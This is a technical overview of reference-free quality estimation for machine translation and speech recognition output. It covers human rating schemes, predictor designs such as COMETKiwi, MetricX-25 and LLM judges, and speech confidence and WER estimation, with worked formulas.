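# Quality estimation: judging translation and speech system outputs without references

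## What quality estimation is and why deployed systems need it

Quality estimation (QE) automatically predicts how good a machine translation or speech transcript is, using only the input and the output. More familiar evaluation methods compare the output with a reference, a correct translation or transcript that people have made or approved. Developers have references for their test sets because they paid for them in advance. New material, such as a customer email that arrived this morning, has no reference, since it would not need machine translation if a correct translation already existed.

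Most well-known metrics are reference-based, so they are unavailable when somebody has to use the output. BLEU measures how many of a translation's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and chrF does something similar with sequences of characters. In speech recognition, word error rate (WER) compares the output with a reference transcript and divides the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words by the number of words in the reference. Suppose a nurse dictates "the nurse gave her fifteen milligrams at nine this morning", and the system returns "the nurse gave fifty milligrams at about nine this morning". The output has lost "her", turned "fifteen" into "fifty" and gained "about". That makes three errors over ten reference words, a WER of 30%. WER counts the three errors equally, though only the wrong dose could hurt the patient.

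References are hard to get even for people who plan ahead. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, runs public contests called shared tasks, in which teams work on the same test data and the organisers score their submissions against human judgments. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 of the 16 language pairs in that year's contest on translation evaluation had professional references. English–Italian had none by design, and the English–Maasai references were not ready in time. References can also be wrong. In *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012) found mistakes in translations they had bought from a professional agency, including a French sentence in which a car scraped a "plank of concrete" instead of a crash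 barrier.

Much commercial translation is localisation, the adaptation of software, manuals and marketing copy for another market. Localisation is usually done by post-editing, in which people correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026) point out in *LocQE* that the resulting references tend to resemble the machine output they started from, which biases a reference-based metric towards whichever system produced the first draft.

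### What a predictor returns

QE works on segments, which range from one sentence to a paragraph. Lavie and colleagues give a very short example, in which the Italian source "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is machine-translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The translation is good English, and its errors show up only in a comparison with the source, so a spelling or grammar checker can't replace QE.

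The predictor can give the whole segment a score, which is 25% in the illustration. It can also mark error spans, the stretches of the output that are wrong (here presumably "I" and "Spanish"), and label each as a minor or major error. In 2026 WMT added a yes/no label to its contest. WMT (2026) describes the goal as finding segments that people can publish or read "without further human intervention", so the right label for the Italian sentence is obviously no. WMT forbids references for this task to match the conditions of real use.

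The three forms carry different amounts of information. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, derive all of them from a single list of errors, each with a severity from 1 to 4. The spans are the marked errors. The score is the negative sum of the severities, so a segment with errors of severity 2, 1 and 3 gets –6. The label marks a segment as error-free when its score is 0. The score alone does not show which words are wrong, so a post-editor gets the most from the spans, while a publishing pipeline may need only the label.

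### The human judgments that predictors imitate

A score or label is meaningful only when it is tied to human judgment. Developers train predictors on human ratings, or at least check predictors against them. Four kinds of human judgment are most common.

In direct assessment (DA), the simplest method, a rater gives the translation a score from 0 to 100. Translators of any level can do this quickly, but some raters are stricter than others, so researchers typically normalise the scores before averaging them into a target for QE (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs*). A DA score also doesn't show where the errors are.

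In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a trained annotator marks each error, classifies it (as a matter of accuracy, terminology or style, for example) and assigns a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. Under the weights that WMT (2025) published, the score starts at 0 and loses 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major error and 0.1 for each minor punctuation error. Suppose an annotator judging the translation "I don't speak Spanish!" marks "Spanish" as major, "I" in place of "we" as minor, and the exclamation mark as minor punctuation. The score is –5 – 1 – 0.1 = –6.1. A colleague who thinks it matters who is speaking could follow the same rules, mark "I" as major too and arrive at –10.1.

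MQM scores have no lower bound, so a long paragraph with six major errors scores –30, below the –25 that WMT assigns to an untranslated segment. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) add in *Error Span Annotation* that if a segment with two major errors is repeated within the same text, the score falls from –10 to –20, though the translation is no worse. They also estimate that annotating a segment can cost up to about ten times as much with MQM as with DA, because the work is slower and the trained annotators charge more.

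Their alternative, Error Span Annotation (ESA), combines the two. Raters first mark errors as minor or major, without classifying them, and then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100 with their own marks still in view. The WMT guidelines for 2025 anchored the scale with words: 0 is "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Some examples from the paper give a feel for the numbers:

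- A German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data into a form. The rater gave it 70.
- A gardening sentence about collards, kale and chard came out with cabbages and lard in it, and got 17.
- A transcript line that lost its speaker tag got 86.

The last of these shows why the yes/no label in WMT's 2026 contest needs two conditions. A segment counts as error-free if its human score is at least 85 and the rater has marked no error in it. The line without its speaker tag passes on the score and fails on the marks. (The 2026 raters used a variant, contrastive ESA, in which they judge several translations of the same text together.)

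The fourth measure, HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate), uses post-editing that people do anyway. It is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements a post-editor makes, divided by the number of words in the corrected version. A post-editor who changes "I don't speak Spanish" to "We don't speak Italian" replaces two of the four words, so the HTER is 0.5 if punctuation does not count. Lower is better, as with WER, whereas higher is better for DA, MQM and ESA. Localisation companies have large stores of post-edits and few ratings, so edit-based signals are attractive to them. But HTER measures the amount of editing, not the harm an error could do. If a translation drops the word "not" from a sentence whose corrected version has twenty words, the repair takes one insertion and the HTER is 0.05. Results also depend on the post-editor's habits, and Zhao and colleagues report that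 researchers disagree about whether HTER can stand in for a human rating.

These judgments can differ widely between groups of annotators. Kocmi and colleagues took English–German translations by 12 systems and one human translator that MQM annotators had already marked for WMT, and had new groups annotate them again, some with MQM and some with ESA. The new MQM annotators, all experienced professionals, marked 0.53 errors per segment, while the WMT annotators had marked 3.37. The average score was –1.2 in the new campaign and –7.1 in the WMT one, for the same translations under nearly the same rules. One of the two ESA groups marked more than twice as many errors as the other but still gave slightly higher scores.

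The ranking of the systems hardly changed, however. The new MQM annotators ordered 94.9% of the 78 possible pairs of systems the same way as the WMT annotators, and ESA did equally well. Human ratings are therefore fairly consistent about which system is better on average, but much less consistent about what a particular score means. This is a problem for QE because a deployed system has to act on single outputs. An operator who wants to publish everything above a certain score needs that score to be meaningful, and it can only be as meaningful as the ratings behind it.

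### Four uses in deployment

Callison-Burch and colleagues listed the likely applications of quality estimation in 2012, and the list is still relevant. Current systems mostly use the score for one of four purposes.

- **Publish.** Outputs with a high enough score go straight to the reader and no person checks them. This saves the most money, and an error that the predictor misses reaches the public.
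- **Route.** The score determines what happens to the output next: publication, a second attempt by a stronger and more expensive system, or a human post-editor.
- **Filter.** Bad outputs are thrown away. A translation agency may drop segments that would take longer to repair than to translate afresh, and developers remove poor sentence pairs from training data.
- **Flag.** The reader gets the output together with a warning that it may be wrong. This helps most where the reader does not know the source language and has no other way to judge.

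Machine Translate's community wiki page *Quality estimation* lists hybrid translation, which combines machine and human work, as the main use. Which mistakes are tolerable depends on the use. Losing many good sentences does little harm when filtering training data from a large supply, but even one bad sentence can do serious harm in medical instructions published unchecked. The choice of threshold, the score at which a translation is handled differently, depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

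QE also has to be much cheaper than the human review it replaces. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) presents a scorer for routing translations and filtering data, with cost as a main design criterion. The scorer prompts a commercial large language model for scores only, without lists of errors or justifications, and sends it up to 20 segments at a time. Scoring the official 2026 WMT test data this way took 68.2 million input tokens (word pieces) and 10.7 million output tokens.

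### How QE differs from a confidence score

Translation and speech systems produce their own quality signal. As a system generates text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and developers can combine the probabilities of the chosen words into a confidence score. This takes almost no extra computation. But the score measures only how likely the output was according to the system that produced it. If the system learned a wrong translation for a technical term from its training data, it will give that translation a high probability every time.

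A separate QE predictor takes the source and the output as input, so it can score text from any system, including a commercial service that doesn't provide probabilities. It may catch a wrong term, as long as its own training data did not contain the same mistake.

The boundary between quality estimation (QE) and a translation system's own confidence is not sharp. Some QE predictors take the system's internal numbers as inputs, called glass-box features. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* presents signals from the translation model's own probabilities as a form of QE. In its experiments, these signals rivalled strong trained predictors in their correlation with human judgments, as long as the model was well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it was right. The useful distinction is therefore whether the signal comes from the translation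 system or a separate predictor, and the separate predictor is not necessarily better.

### Origins

Speech recognition researchers were using confidence scores before the translation field took them up. *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) was the first detailed study of them in translation. Blatz and colleagues tried to predict whether whole sentences and single words were correct in Chinese-to-English output from a 2003 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. A transcribed word is usually either right or wrong, but a sentence has many acceptable translations, so they first had to propose several definitions of "correct". By 2009, Lucia Specia and others had set out what became the standard method, in which people score a sample of translations and a machine learning algorithm learns to predict those scores from measurable features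 of the text.

WMT held its first shared task in 2006 and added one on quality estimation in 2012. Eleven teams estimated the quality of English-to-Spanish news translations from a single system. Three professional post-editors rated how much effort each translation would take to correct, from 1 (incomprehensible, must be translated from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing needed). They found this difficult even when they could see a corrected version. The organisers removed every sentence whose highest and lowest ratings differed by more than one point, which left 442 of the 604 candidates for the test set. The test was probably easier than everyday use because it left out the sentences the post-editors disagreed on most. WMT ran separate contests for quality estimation and reference-based metrics until 2025, when it merged them, so methods with and without a reference now compete on the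 same translations.

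## How translation quality predictors are built

Since Specia and others set out their method in 2009, predictors have differed mainly in how they get the numbers that describe a translation. Engineers used to choose which numbers to use by hand, and later neural networks learned them. Some of the newest predictors skip these numbers and have a large language model (LLM) list the translation's errors.

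### Hand-made features and the first neural predictors

The hand-chosen numbers, called features, included the length of the source sentence, the amount of punctuation in the source and the translation, and the translation's probability under a statistical model of the target language. QuEst, a toolkit that Specia's group released in 2013, computed dozens of features automatically and passed them to a regression model, which was fitted to predict the human scores. This took little computation, and users could see every input. But the features captured little of the meaning. A translation that turns "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty milligrams" has about the same length and punctuation as the correct one, and probably gets a similar score.

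The Predictor-Estimator model of 2017 used neural networks to find the features. Its developers first trained one network, the predictor, to predict words in translations, using ordinary parallel text (sentences with their human translations). To do this well, the network must represent how the source relates to the translation. They then trained a second network, the estimator, to produce a quality score from those internal representations, using a much smaller set of rated translations. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* criticises such models for needing heavy computation and many rated examples from the right kind of text. The trained predictors below still learn about language from plentiful text and about quality from scarce ratings.

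### Probabilities from a translating model

A confidence score needs no ratings at all, and the simplest one averages the log-probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the translation. For a translation of T tokens, *Unsupervised Quality Estimation* defines it as:

TP = (1/T) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token T)]

TP is the average natural logarithm of p, the probability of each token given the source and the tokens before it. Suppose a three-token translation has probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their logarithms are –0.11, –0.22 and –2.30, so TP is –0.88. If the last token had a probability of 0.7, TP would be –0.23. Dividing by T, the number of tokens, keeps long translations from scoring worse just because they are long.

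The spread of the token probabilities is a second signal, because an average can hide a low-probability token. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5. A third signal is entropy, which is high when the system spreads its probability over many candidate words at one step. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, gives a fourth. The operator translates the sentence several times with different parts switched off, and large differences between the results suggest an unreliable translation. All these signals require access to the inside of the system, and dropout multiplies the computation by the number of repeats.

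Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, turned the idea into a predictor that works on anyone's translations. They give Google's open model Gemma 3 12B a source and a finished translation, and the score is the average log-probability that Gemma assigns to that translation. Because raw probabilities track quality only loosely, they first tuned the model with a method from Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*. They collected 16 translations of each source segment from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, and scored them with CometKiwi-XXL, a large version of the COMETKiwi predictor described below. Then they adjusted Gemma until its log-probabilities rose and fell with those scores. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative Pearson correlation over the k translations of one source:

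loss = –(1/k) × Σ [(ℓ – mean of ℓ) / (standard deviation of ℓ)] × [(q – mean of q) / (standard deviation of q)]

In this formula, ℓ is a translation's log-probability and q is its CometKiwi score. A second term trains the model to produce the best of the sampled translations. In their earlier experiments, Wu and colleagues needed only 2,009 English source sentences for each target language.

This method used no new human ratings, but it still depends on them indirectly because CometKiwi-XXL learned from them. Gemma may also pick up CometKiwi's mistakes along with its judgments. Wu and Monz tuned on the source texts of the WMT test set, so their tuning data matched the test better than a deployed system's normally would.

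The method has two weaknesses in practice. Because Pearson correlation ignores scale, the scores don't show whether a translation is good enough to publish, though one at –0.3 should be better than one at –0.6. The model also gives much higher scores to its own translations. Wu and Monz had entered the same model in WMT's translation contest, so it was scoring its own translations.

### Fine-tuned encoders: COMETKiwi

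COMETKiwi, from the translation company Unbabel and the Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, is a good example of the standard trained design. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) start from encoders that other developers had already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. An encoder is a network that turns each token of a text into a vector (a list of numbers) and generates no text. Rei and colleagues fine-tuned these encoders, continuing their training on rated translations.

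1. The source and the translation go into the encoder together as one sequence. Each token's vector therefore depends on both texts, which lets the network pick up a mismatch such as "italiano" against "Spanish".
2. Each of the encoder's layers (24 in two of the three encoders they tried) produces its own set of vectors. The model takes a weighted average over the layers. It learns the weights in training and can set the weight of an unhelpful layer to exactly zero.
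3. The model keeps one vector, the one for a marker at the start of the sequence, to represent the whole pair. Researchers call this step pooling.
4. A small network of two layers turns that vector into a single number, the predicted score.

A parallel branch takes the vector for the first piece of each translated word and labels the word OK or BAD.

The number in step 4 has to imitate a human score. The usual way to correct DA scores for strict and lenient raters is z-normalisation:

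z = (x – m) / s

The standardized score is (x − m) / s, where x is the score a rater gave, m is the mean of all that rater's scores, and s is their standard deviation. Suppose Anna's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and Ben's average 85 with a standard deviation of 5. Anna's 75 becomes 1.5 and Ben's 85 becomes 0, so Anna's score is the more favorable judgment even though it is lower before standardizing.

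Converting each rater's scores to z-scores works only if the raters saw a similar mix of translations. If one rater happened to get output from the best systems, the conversion removes part of a real difference in quality. A z-score of 0 is average for the rater who gave it, so a predictor trained on z-scores returns a position relative to other translations, not a percentage.

During training, the loss combines the errors in the segment score and the word labels:

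loss = λₛ × ½(y – ŷ)² + λ𝓌 × W

W = –(1/n) × Σ wᵢ × log p(correct label of word i)

The human score is y and the prediction is ŷ. Because their difference is squared, a prediction that is off by 2 adds four times as much to the loss as one that is off by 1. W is large when the model gives low probability to the correct OK or BAD labels of the n words. The factor wᵢ can compensate for one label being rarer than the other. The two λ values set the balance between the tasks, and with λ𝓌 at zero, the model learns only from segment scores.

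The training data came in two batches. The first was 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019, rated by direct assessment (DA). The input for this batch included references, which gave the model more varied examples. The second batch was made for quality estimation and had only sources and translations. Its main component had 7,000 training segments for each of seven language pairs, according to Zhao and colleagues. Rei and colleagues added 500 rated examples for each pair that had no training data.

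Tests of the 2022 version of COMETKIWI measured Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predictor and the raters put the translations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The model built on InfoXLM, one of the three encoders, averaged 0.635 when trained on segment scores and 0.637 with word labels added. A weighted average of six models reached 0.666 but took about six times the computation. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger models gained up to 10 points of correlation (0.10 on this scale) over the 2022 version.

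Companies can train the same design on data they already own. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* (Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues, 2025) describes the predictors of Phrase, a translation software company that chose its encoders partly for memory use and speed. Phrase first trained the predictors on post-edits in 226 language pairs, with chrF as the target. On a test set of expert MQM annotations, the resulting scores were almost unrelated to the experts' ranking, with a Kendall's τ (another rank correlation between –1 and 1) of 0.08 to 0.10. Further training on a balanced mix of MQM and chrF targets raised τ to between 0.23 and 0.26.

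Training on MQM targets alone in the second stage was riskier. One model trained this way had the highest τ of any encoder on that test set, 0.26, but a τ of only 0.01 on another. So post-edits are a poor replacement for expert ratings, but using them in addition to the ratings seems to help.

### Fine-tuned LLMs: MetricX-25

MetricX-25, Google's 2025 predictor, keeps this design but uses a much larger network. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, start from Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with about 560 million in InfoXLM. They convert Gemma from a text generator into an encoder, average the vectors of all the tokens, and add a final layer that outputs one number.

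The input is a labelled text with the source, the translation and the names of both languages. If a language has several major dialects, its label includes the country, because a correct translation from one dialect to another can look like untranslated text. The last line gives the type of score wanted, MQM or ESA.

Training has two stages, first on a large set of ratings and then on a smaller, more precise one. WMT has DA scores for nearly 50 language pairs, mostly from non-experts, while MQM scores come from professional translators and exist for only a few pairs.

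- **Stage one** uses z-normalised DA scores from 2015 to 2023. The developers average them for each segment, reverse the sign (their MQM scale counts penalties upwards, so lower is better) and cut off values outside the range –1 to 1.
- **Stage two** mixes equal amounts of DA and MQM data. This time the DA scores are raw and rescaled to the MQM range, so that the model has only one scale to learn. The DA examples carry the label "ESA", since the two kinds of score are distributed similarly.

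Both stages include a small number of artificial bad translations of kinds that are rare in the WMT data, such as fluent text unrelated to the source. In validation tests, a model trained on both kinds of score did about as well on each as a model trained on that kind alone. Limited resources allowed only one run of each experiment, so small differences between the training recipes may be due to chance.

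Earlier versions of MetricX capped the penalty at 25. MetricX-25 has no cap, because human penalties for WMT's longer segments can exceed 25. The main version also accepts a reference when there is one, so a developer with a test set and an operator without one can use the same model.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no training on ratings. The developer prompts a general-purpose model for a score or a list of errors. GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, is the best-known family of such prompts.

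In *GEMBA-MQM V2*, Junczys-Dowmunt (2025) prompts GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to annotate like an MQM rater. The prompt contains definitions of the error types, one worked example and the whole source document. The model labels each error as critical, major or minor and gives its type and a short description. It doesn't mark exact spans, which is difficult for LLMs. The score uses WMT's MQM weights and adds a critical level, which deducts 25 points per error.

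The answers vary a lot from run to run, so Junczys-Dowmunt runs the prompt ten times. One of the test segments is the headline "Siso's depictions of land, water center new gallery exhibition", in which "center" is a verb. The German translation turns "water center" into a noun, *Wasserzentrum*. Five runs gave the translation –6, three gave it –11, one –50 and one –55. The two runs with the lowest scores each listed two critical errors, while the other eight listed none.

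To combine the runs, Junczys-Dowmunt removes outliers (more than two standard deviations from the mean, here the –55), sorts the rest from best to worst and divides each score by its rank:

score = (–6/1 – 6/2 – 6/3 – 6/4 – 6/5 – 11/6 – 11/7 – 11/8 – 50/9) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9) = –8.5

The plain average of the same nine runs is –12.6. The formula gives more weight to the better scores because LLMs tend to list errors that do not exist, but a real error found by only some runs still lowers the result. The gain is small for ten times the computation. On the WMT 2024 data, the combined score had an average correlation of 0.728 with human judgments, compared with 0.716 to 0.723 for the single runs.

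*TASER* (Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues, 2025) uses a reasoning model, an LLM that generates a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The model, OpenAI's o3, gave better results with a structured prompt that included instructions on what to check than with an open-ended one. High reasoning effort did not improve results over low effort.

The TASER paper presents visible reasoning as an advantage of its approach, but acknowledges in its limitations that OpenAI does not show users o3's intermediate steps. It also warns that o3 may have seen the WMT 2024 test data in training. No other judge in the comparison used the TASER prompt, so the prompt may account for some of the improvement.

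In FACET, the 2026 WMT entry from the previous section, Kim and colleagues prompt GPT-4.1-mini three times, each time for a different kind of error, instead of repeating the same judgment. The accuracy prompt includes the source and the translation. The fluency prompt includes only the translated segment, so that the model judges it purely as writing. The consistency prompt includes the whole translated document, without the source, and the model checks it for names and terms that change between passages.

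In a German translation of a Czech news item about a workshop that made metal files, the fluency pass flagged a noun that had the wrong gender. The accuracy pass flagged a phrase that mistranslated the file-makers as pilgrims.

A program then merges the lists. It drops the mildest consistency errors because, in languages with many word endings, the model often labeled normal changes of ending as inconsistencies. The consistency pass had little effect, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the model's unreliability on long documents. It changed the score of 10.1% of items and the error-free label of only 0.7%, and it left the ranking of translation systems unchanged. They had no human ratings to compare with when they wrote, so it was still unclear whether splitting the task helped.

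### Predictors that mark the errors

xCOMET, published in 2024, added error spans to the COMET design. It predicts a segment score and also tags parts of the translation as minor, major or critical errors. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026), in *CompactQE*, point out that it does not give the type of error, so a post-editor sees where the problem is and has to work out what it is.

An LLM can supply the error type, but it writes out the wrong words, and a program then has to find them in the translation. If the error is a comma or an article that occurs several times, the program can't determine which one is wrong. In the English–German MQM data from WMT 2024, 21% of the marked errors had text that appeared more than once in the translation. Google's GemSpanEval, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B, therefore also writes out enough neighbouring words to make the passage unique, as Juraska and colleagues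 describe.

Guttmann and colleagues wanted the same information from models small enough to run on a company's own graphics card, because many firms cannot send confidential text to a commercial service. They tested three open models with about 9 to 30 billion parameters. They used a single prompt to request a score, the errors with their types, a correction for each, and a fully corrected translation. They left out the surrounding document to save memory.

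They then removed errors whose quoted words did not occur in the translation, and duplicates of the same error under several severities. On Czech–German, this deleted 50.4% of the errors listed by Qwen3-VL-30B, 17.9% of those from Gemma 3 27B, and 6.9% of those from Google's commercial Gemini 3 Flash, which had the same prompt. The filter can't catch an entry that quotes real words but wrongly marks them as an error, so people still need to check the remaining lists.

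### Predictors that compare translations

All the predictors described so far judge one translation at a time. People often find it easier to say which of two translations is better than to score one, and some newer predictors use this. COMETpoly, which Lavie and colleagues describe among the 2025 WMT entries, still scores a single translation, but one version also gets two other systems' translations of the same source as context.

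*PEAR* (2026) goes further and predicts only a difference. The input is a source with two translations, a and b. The output Δ(a,b) is positive if a is better and negative if b is better, and close to zero if they are about equally good. The training target is the human score of a minus the human score of b, so existing ratings are enough. The loss has two parts:

loss = H(Δ(a,b) – human difference) + λ × (Δ(a,b) + Δ(b,a))²

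H is the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few odd ratings have less effect on the model. The second part penalises the model if swapping the two translations changes anything except the sign of Δ. If Δ(a,b) is 3, then Δ(b,a) should be –3. A value of –1 would add λ × 4 to the loss.

To test whether the comparison itself helps, the PEAR team also trained ordinary single-translation predictors with the same encoders and data. PEAR agreed better with human judgments on the WMT 2024 data. However, ranking 20 systems by comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons per source segment. Comparing each system with one fixed translation cuts this to about 20. PEAR suits pipelines that choose the best of several candidates, but its predicted difference doesn't help an operator who has one translation and must decide whether to publish it.

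### Cost, data and what a user can check

The families make different demands on an operator.

| Family | Human ratings needed | Computing per segment | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None directly | Almost none for a system's own output, one pass through an LLM for other text | Which tokens had low probability |
| Fine-tuned encoder (COMETKiwi) | Hundreds of thousands | One pass through a model of about half a billion parameters | A score, plus word labels if the developers trained for them |
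| Fine-tuned LLM (MetricX-25) | WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023 | One pass through 12 billion parameters | A score |
| LLM judge (GEMBA-V2, TASER, FACET) | None for training | One to ten requests to a commercial model | Usually a list of errors |
| Small local LLM (CompactQE) | None for training | One long answer on the operator's own hardware | Errors, corrections and a corrected translation |

The encoder is the fastest trained option because it outputs a number in one step, while a judge writes its error list token by token. GEMBA-V2 also sends the whole source document ten times for each segment. That may be fine for comparing a few systems on a test set, but it is expensive for a company that translates millions of segments a day.

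The judges have an advantage in languages with few ratings because they don't need any. Their error lists look much easier to check than a bare score, but a list may not explain the score well. The ten runs on the gallery headline produced quite different lists for the same translation, and a user who saw only one would not know this. A fine-tuned encoder gives the same score every time, though with little explanation. Rei and colleagues tried to explain COMETKiwi's scores by using its attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network connects each token with the others, to highlight suspicious words.

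Commercial judges can also change without warning. Junczys-Dowmunt got good results from GPT-4o in December 2024 and much worse ones in May 2025 from what appeared to be the same model. Only switching to an older, fixed version restored the good results. An operator who had set a threshold for such a judge would have to recheck the threshold after every update.

Combining families can offset some of these weaknesses. Phrase's main entry in 2025 fed two scores into a small regression model, one from a fine-tuned encoder and one from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that lists MQM errors. Hrabal and colleagues report a Kendall's τ of 0.35 for the combination on one of their test sets, against 0.31 for each part alone. Using 15 scores instead of two brought no improvement.

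## How speech outputs are judged without references

The predictors in the previous section compare a translation with a written source. For speech systems, at least one side of the comparison is audio. Transcripts and speech translations are made from recordings, and synthetic speech is audio generated from text.

### Confidence scores for transcripts

Like a translation system, a speech recogniser gives a probability to every token it outputs, and these probabilities are the quality signal that takes the least compute to get. Developers calculate a word's confidence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, averaging them or taking the lowest. If the recogniser outputs "milligrams" as two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the word's confidence is 0.72, 0.85 or 0.8, respectively. For a whole utterance (a stretch of speech, often a sentence), developers can average the log-probabilities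 of its tokens, as TP does for translations.

A confidence of 0.9 is only helpful if about nine in ten such words are right. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) measures the gap with the expected calibration error (ECE). The method sorts n words by confidence, divides them into bins, and compares the total confidence in each bin with the number of correct words:

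ECE = (1/n) × Σ |sum of confidences in the bin – number of correct words in the bin|

Suppose 20 words are split into two bins of ten by confidence. In the high bin the confidences add up to 9.6, but only eight words are right. In the low bin they add up to 6, and seven are right. The ECE is (1.6 + 1)/20 = 0.13. The recogniser is overconfident in the high bin and underconfident in the low one. The paper's diagrams show both faults for LibriSpeech, a standard test set of audiobook readings.

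Most current recognisers are end-to-end, meaning that one network turns audio into text, and their confidence scores are often too high. This is partly because training maximises the probability of the correct next token, which keeps pushing probabilities towards 1 even after the network gets most training examples right. The network also learns which words usually follow each other. "The nurse gave fifty milligrams" is an ordinary sentence, so "fifty" can get a high probability even if the sound was unclear and the speaker said "fifteen".

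*Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found token probabilities unreliable. Some researchers use the entropy of the probabilities instead, or train a small extra network to predict which tokens are wrong. But the problem varies between recognisers. Rumberg and others (2023) got good results on children's speech from plain token probabilities with a CTC (connectionist temporal classification) recogniser. CTC recognisers label short slices of audio without conditioning on the words already transcribed, so their probabilities likely depend more on the sound.

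Better calibration would not help with words the recogniser left out, since a missing word has no probability. Many words can go missing this way. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems, mostly on English read by one speaker. Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER on quiet speech, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered speech, Zoom Scribe's WER was 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's was 8.8%, and nearly all of the difference came from missing words.

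### Predicting the word error rate

Another approach is to train a separate model to estimate the WER. Ahmed Ali and Steve Renals published the first of a line of such models, e-WER, in 2018. *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (2020), the paper on its successor e-WER2, explains how the original worked. It predicted two numbers for each utterance and divided them:

estimated WER = estimated number of errors / estimated number of words in the reference

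The model used evidence from two speech recognisers, one that worked with whole words and one that worked with sequences of letters. Where their transcripts disagreed, at least one was wrong, and the model learned patterns in these disagreements. It also used internal features of the word-based recogniser.

Later versions avoided running a recogniser's decoder, the part that searches for the best transcript. *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (2023) presents Fe-WER, which was designed for speed. It takes vectors for the audio and the transcript from networks already trained on unlabelled data, and averages each set over the utterance. Its predecessor, e-WER3, used a recurrent network, which has to go through the utterance step by step. According to the paper, averaging is faster and the estimates are no worse. Suggested uses include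 ranking alternative transcripts and removing badly transcribed recordings from training data.

These estimators learned from the mistakes of a particular recogniser, so a company that changed recognisers might have to train a new estimator. Park, Chen and Hain (2024), in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, instead trained an estimator on faulty transcripts they had generated to resemble recogniser output. On familiar kinds of recording, it did about as well as estimators made for one recogniser. On Switchboard and CALLHOME, two sets of telephone conversations unlike its training data, its typical error was 17.58% smaller than that of the baseline estimators and its correlation with the true WER was 18.21% higher, both in relative terms.

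The estimates improved further when the training transcripts had about the same WER as the test transcripts. To get this improvement on a new kind of recording, an operator would need a rough idea of the WER before choosing training data for the model that estimates it. Even a perfect estimate would count harmless and dangerous errors equally, because WER does.

### Judging a transcript by its text alone

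NoRefER, which Javadi and others described in 2024, judges a transcript from its text alone. Lathouwers and colleagues explain that it adds a classifier layer to RoBERTa, a language model, and predicts the error rate from the transcript's grammar, syntax and spelling. A developer can rank several hypotheses (candidate transcripts of the same recording) by predicted error without knowing which recognisers produced them. Lathouwers and colleagues use "quality estimation" only for such text-based methods, and "confidence estimation" for any method that uses the audio or the recogniser's internal numbers.

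A text-only model can catch repeated phrases, broken grammar and words that don't exist, but it can't detect a fluent mistake such as "fifty" for "fifteen". It may also give a bad score to an accurate transcript of someone who stumbles over words, which is a problem when the stumbles matter, as in a reading test.

### READ: testing a transcript against the recording

READ, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, does nearly the opposite of NoRefER. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, measure how well a transcript explains the sound and mostly ignore whether it is good writing. They start from Bayes' theorem:

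P(text | speech) ∝ P(speech | text) × P(text)

The probability of a text given the speech is proportional to the probability of the speech given the text, times the probability of the text by itself. Many systems already re-score transcripts with a language model, which estimates the probability of the text by itself. Li and colleagues wanted a separate measure of the probability of the speech given the text, which a text-to-speech model can provide. They use CosyVoice2, which produces speech as a sequence of tokens, each representing a short piece of sound.

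1. The recording is the fixed target. Software converts it into its sequence of speech tokens.
2. CosyVoice2 receives the transcript and predicts the first speech token, then the second, and so on. At every step its input includes the real earlier tokens from the recording, not its own guesses, and it produces no audio.
3. The discrepancy at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real token.
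4. READ is the sum of these discrepancies over the whole recording.

The discrepancy at a step is 0.69 if the real token had a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05. If the speaker says "fifteen milligrams" but the transcript has "fifty milligrams", the discrepancy should jump at "-teen" and return to normal soon afterwards. To find which written word caused a jump, Li and colleagues use the model's attention weights, which connect each speech token to the transcript. They then compute the best match that keeps both sequences in order.

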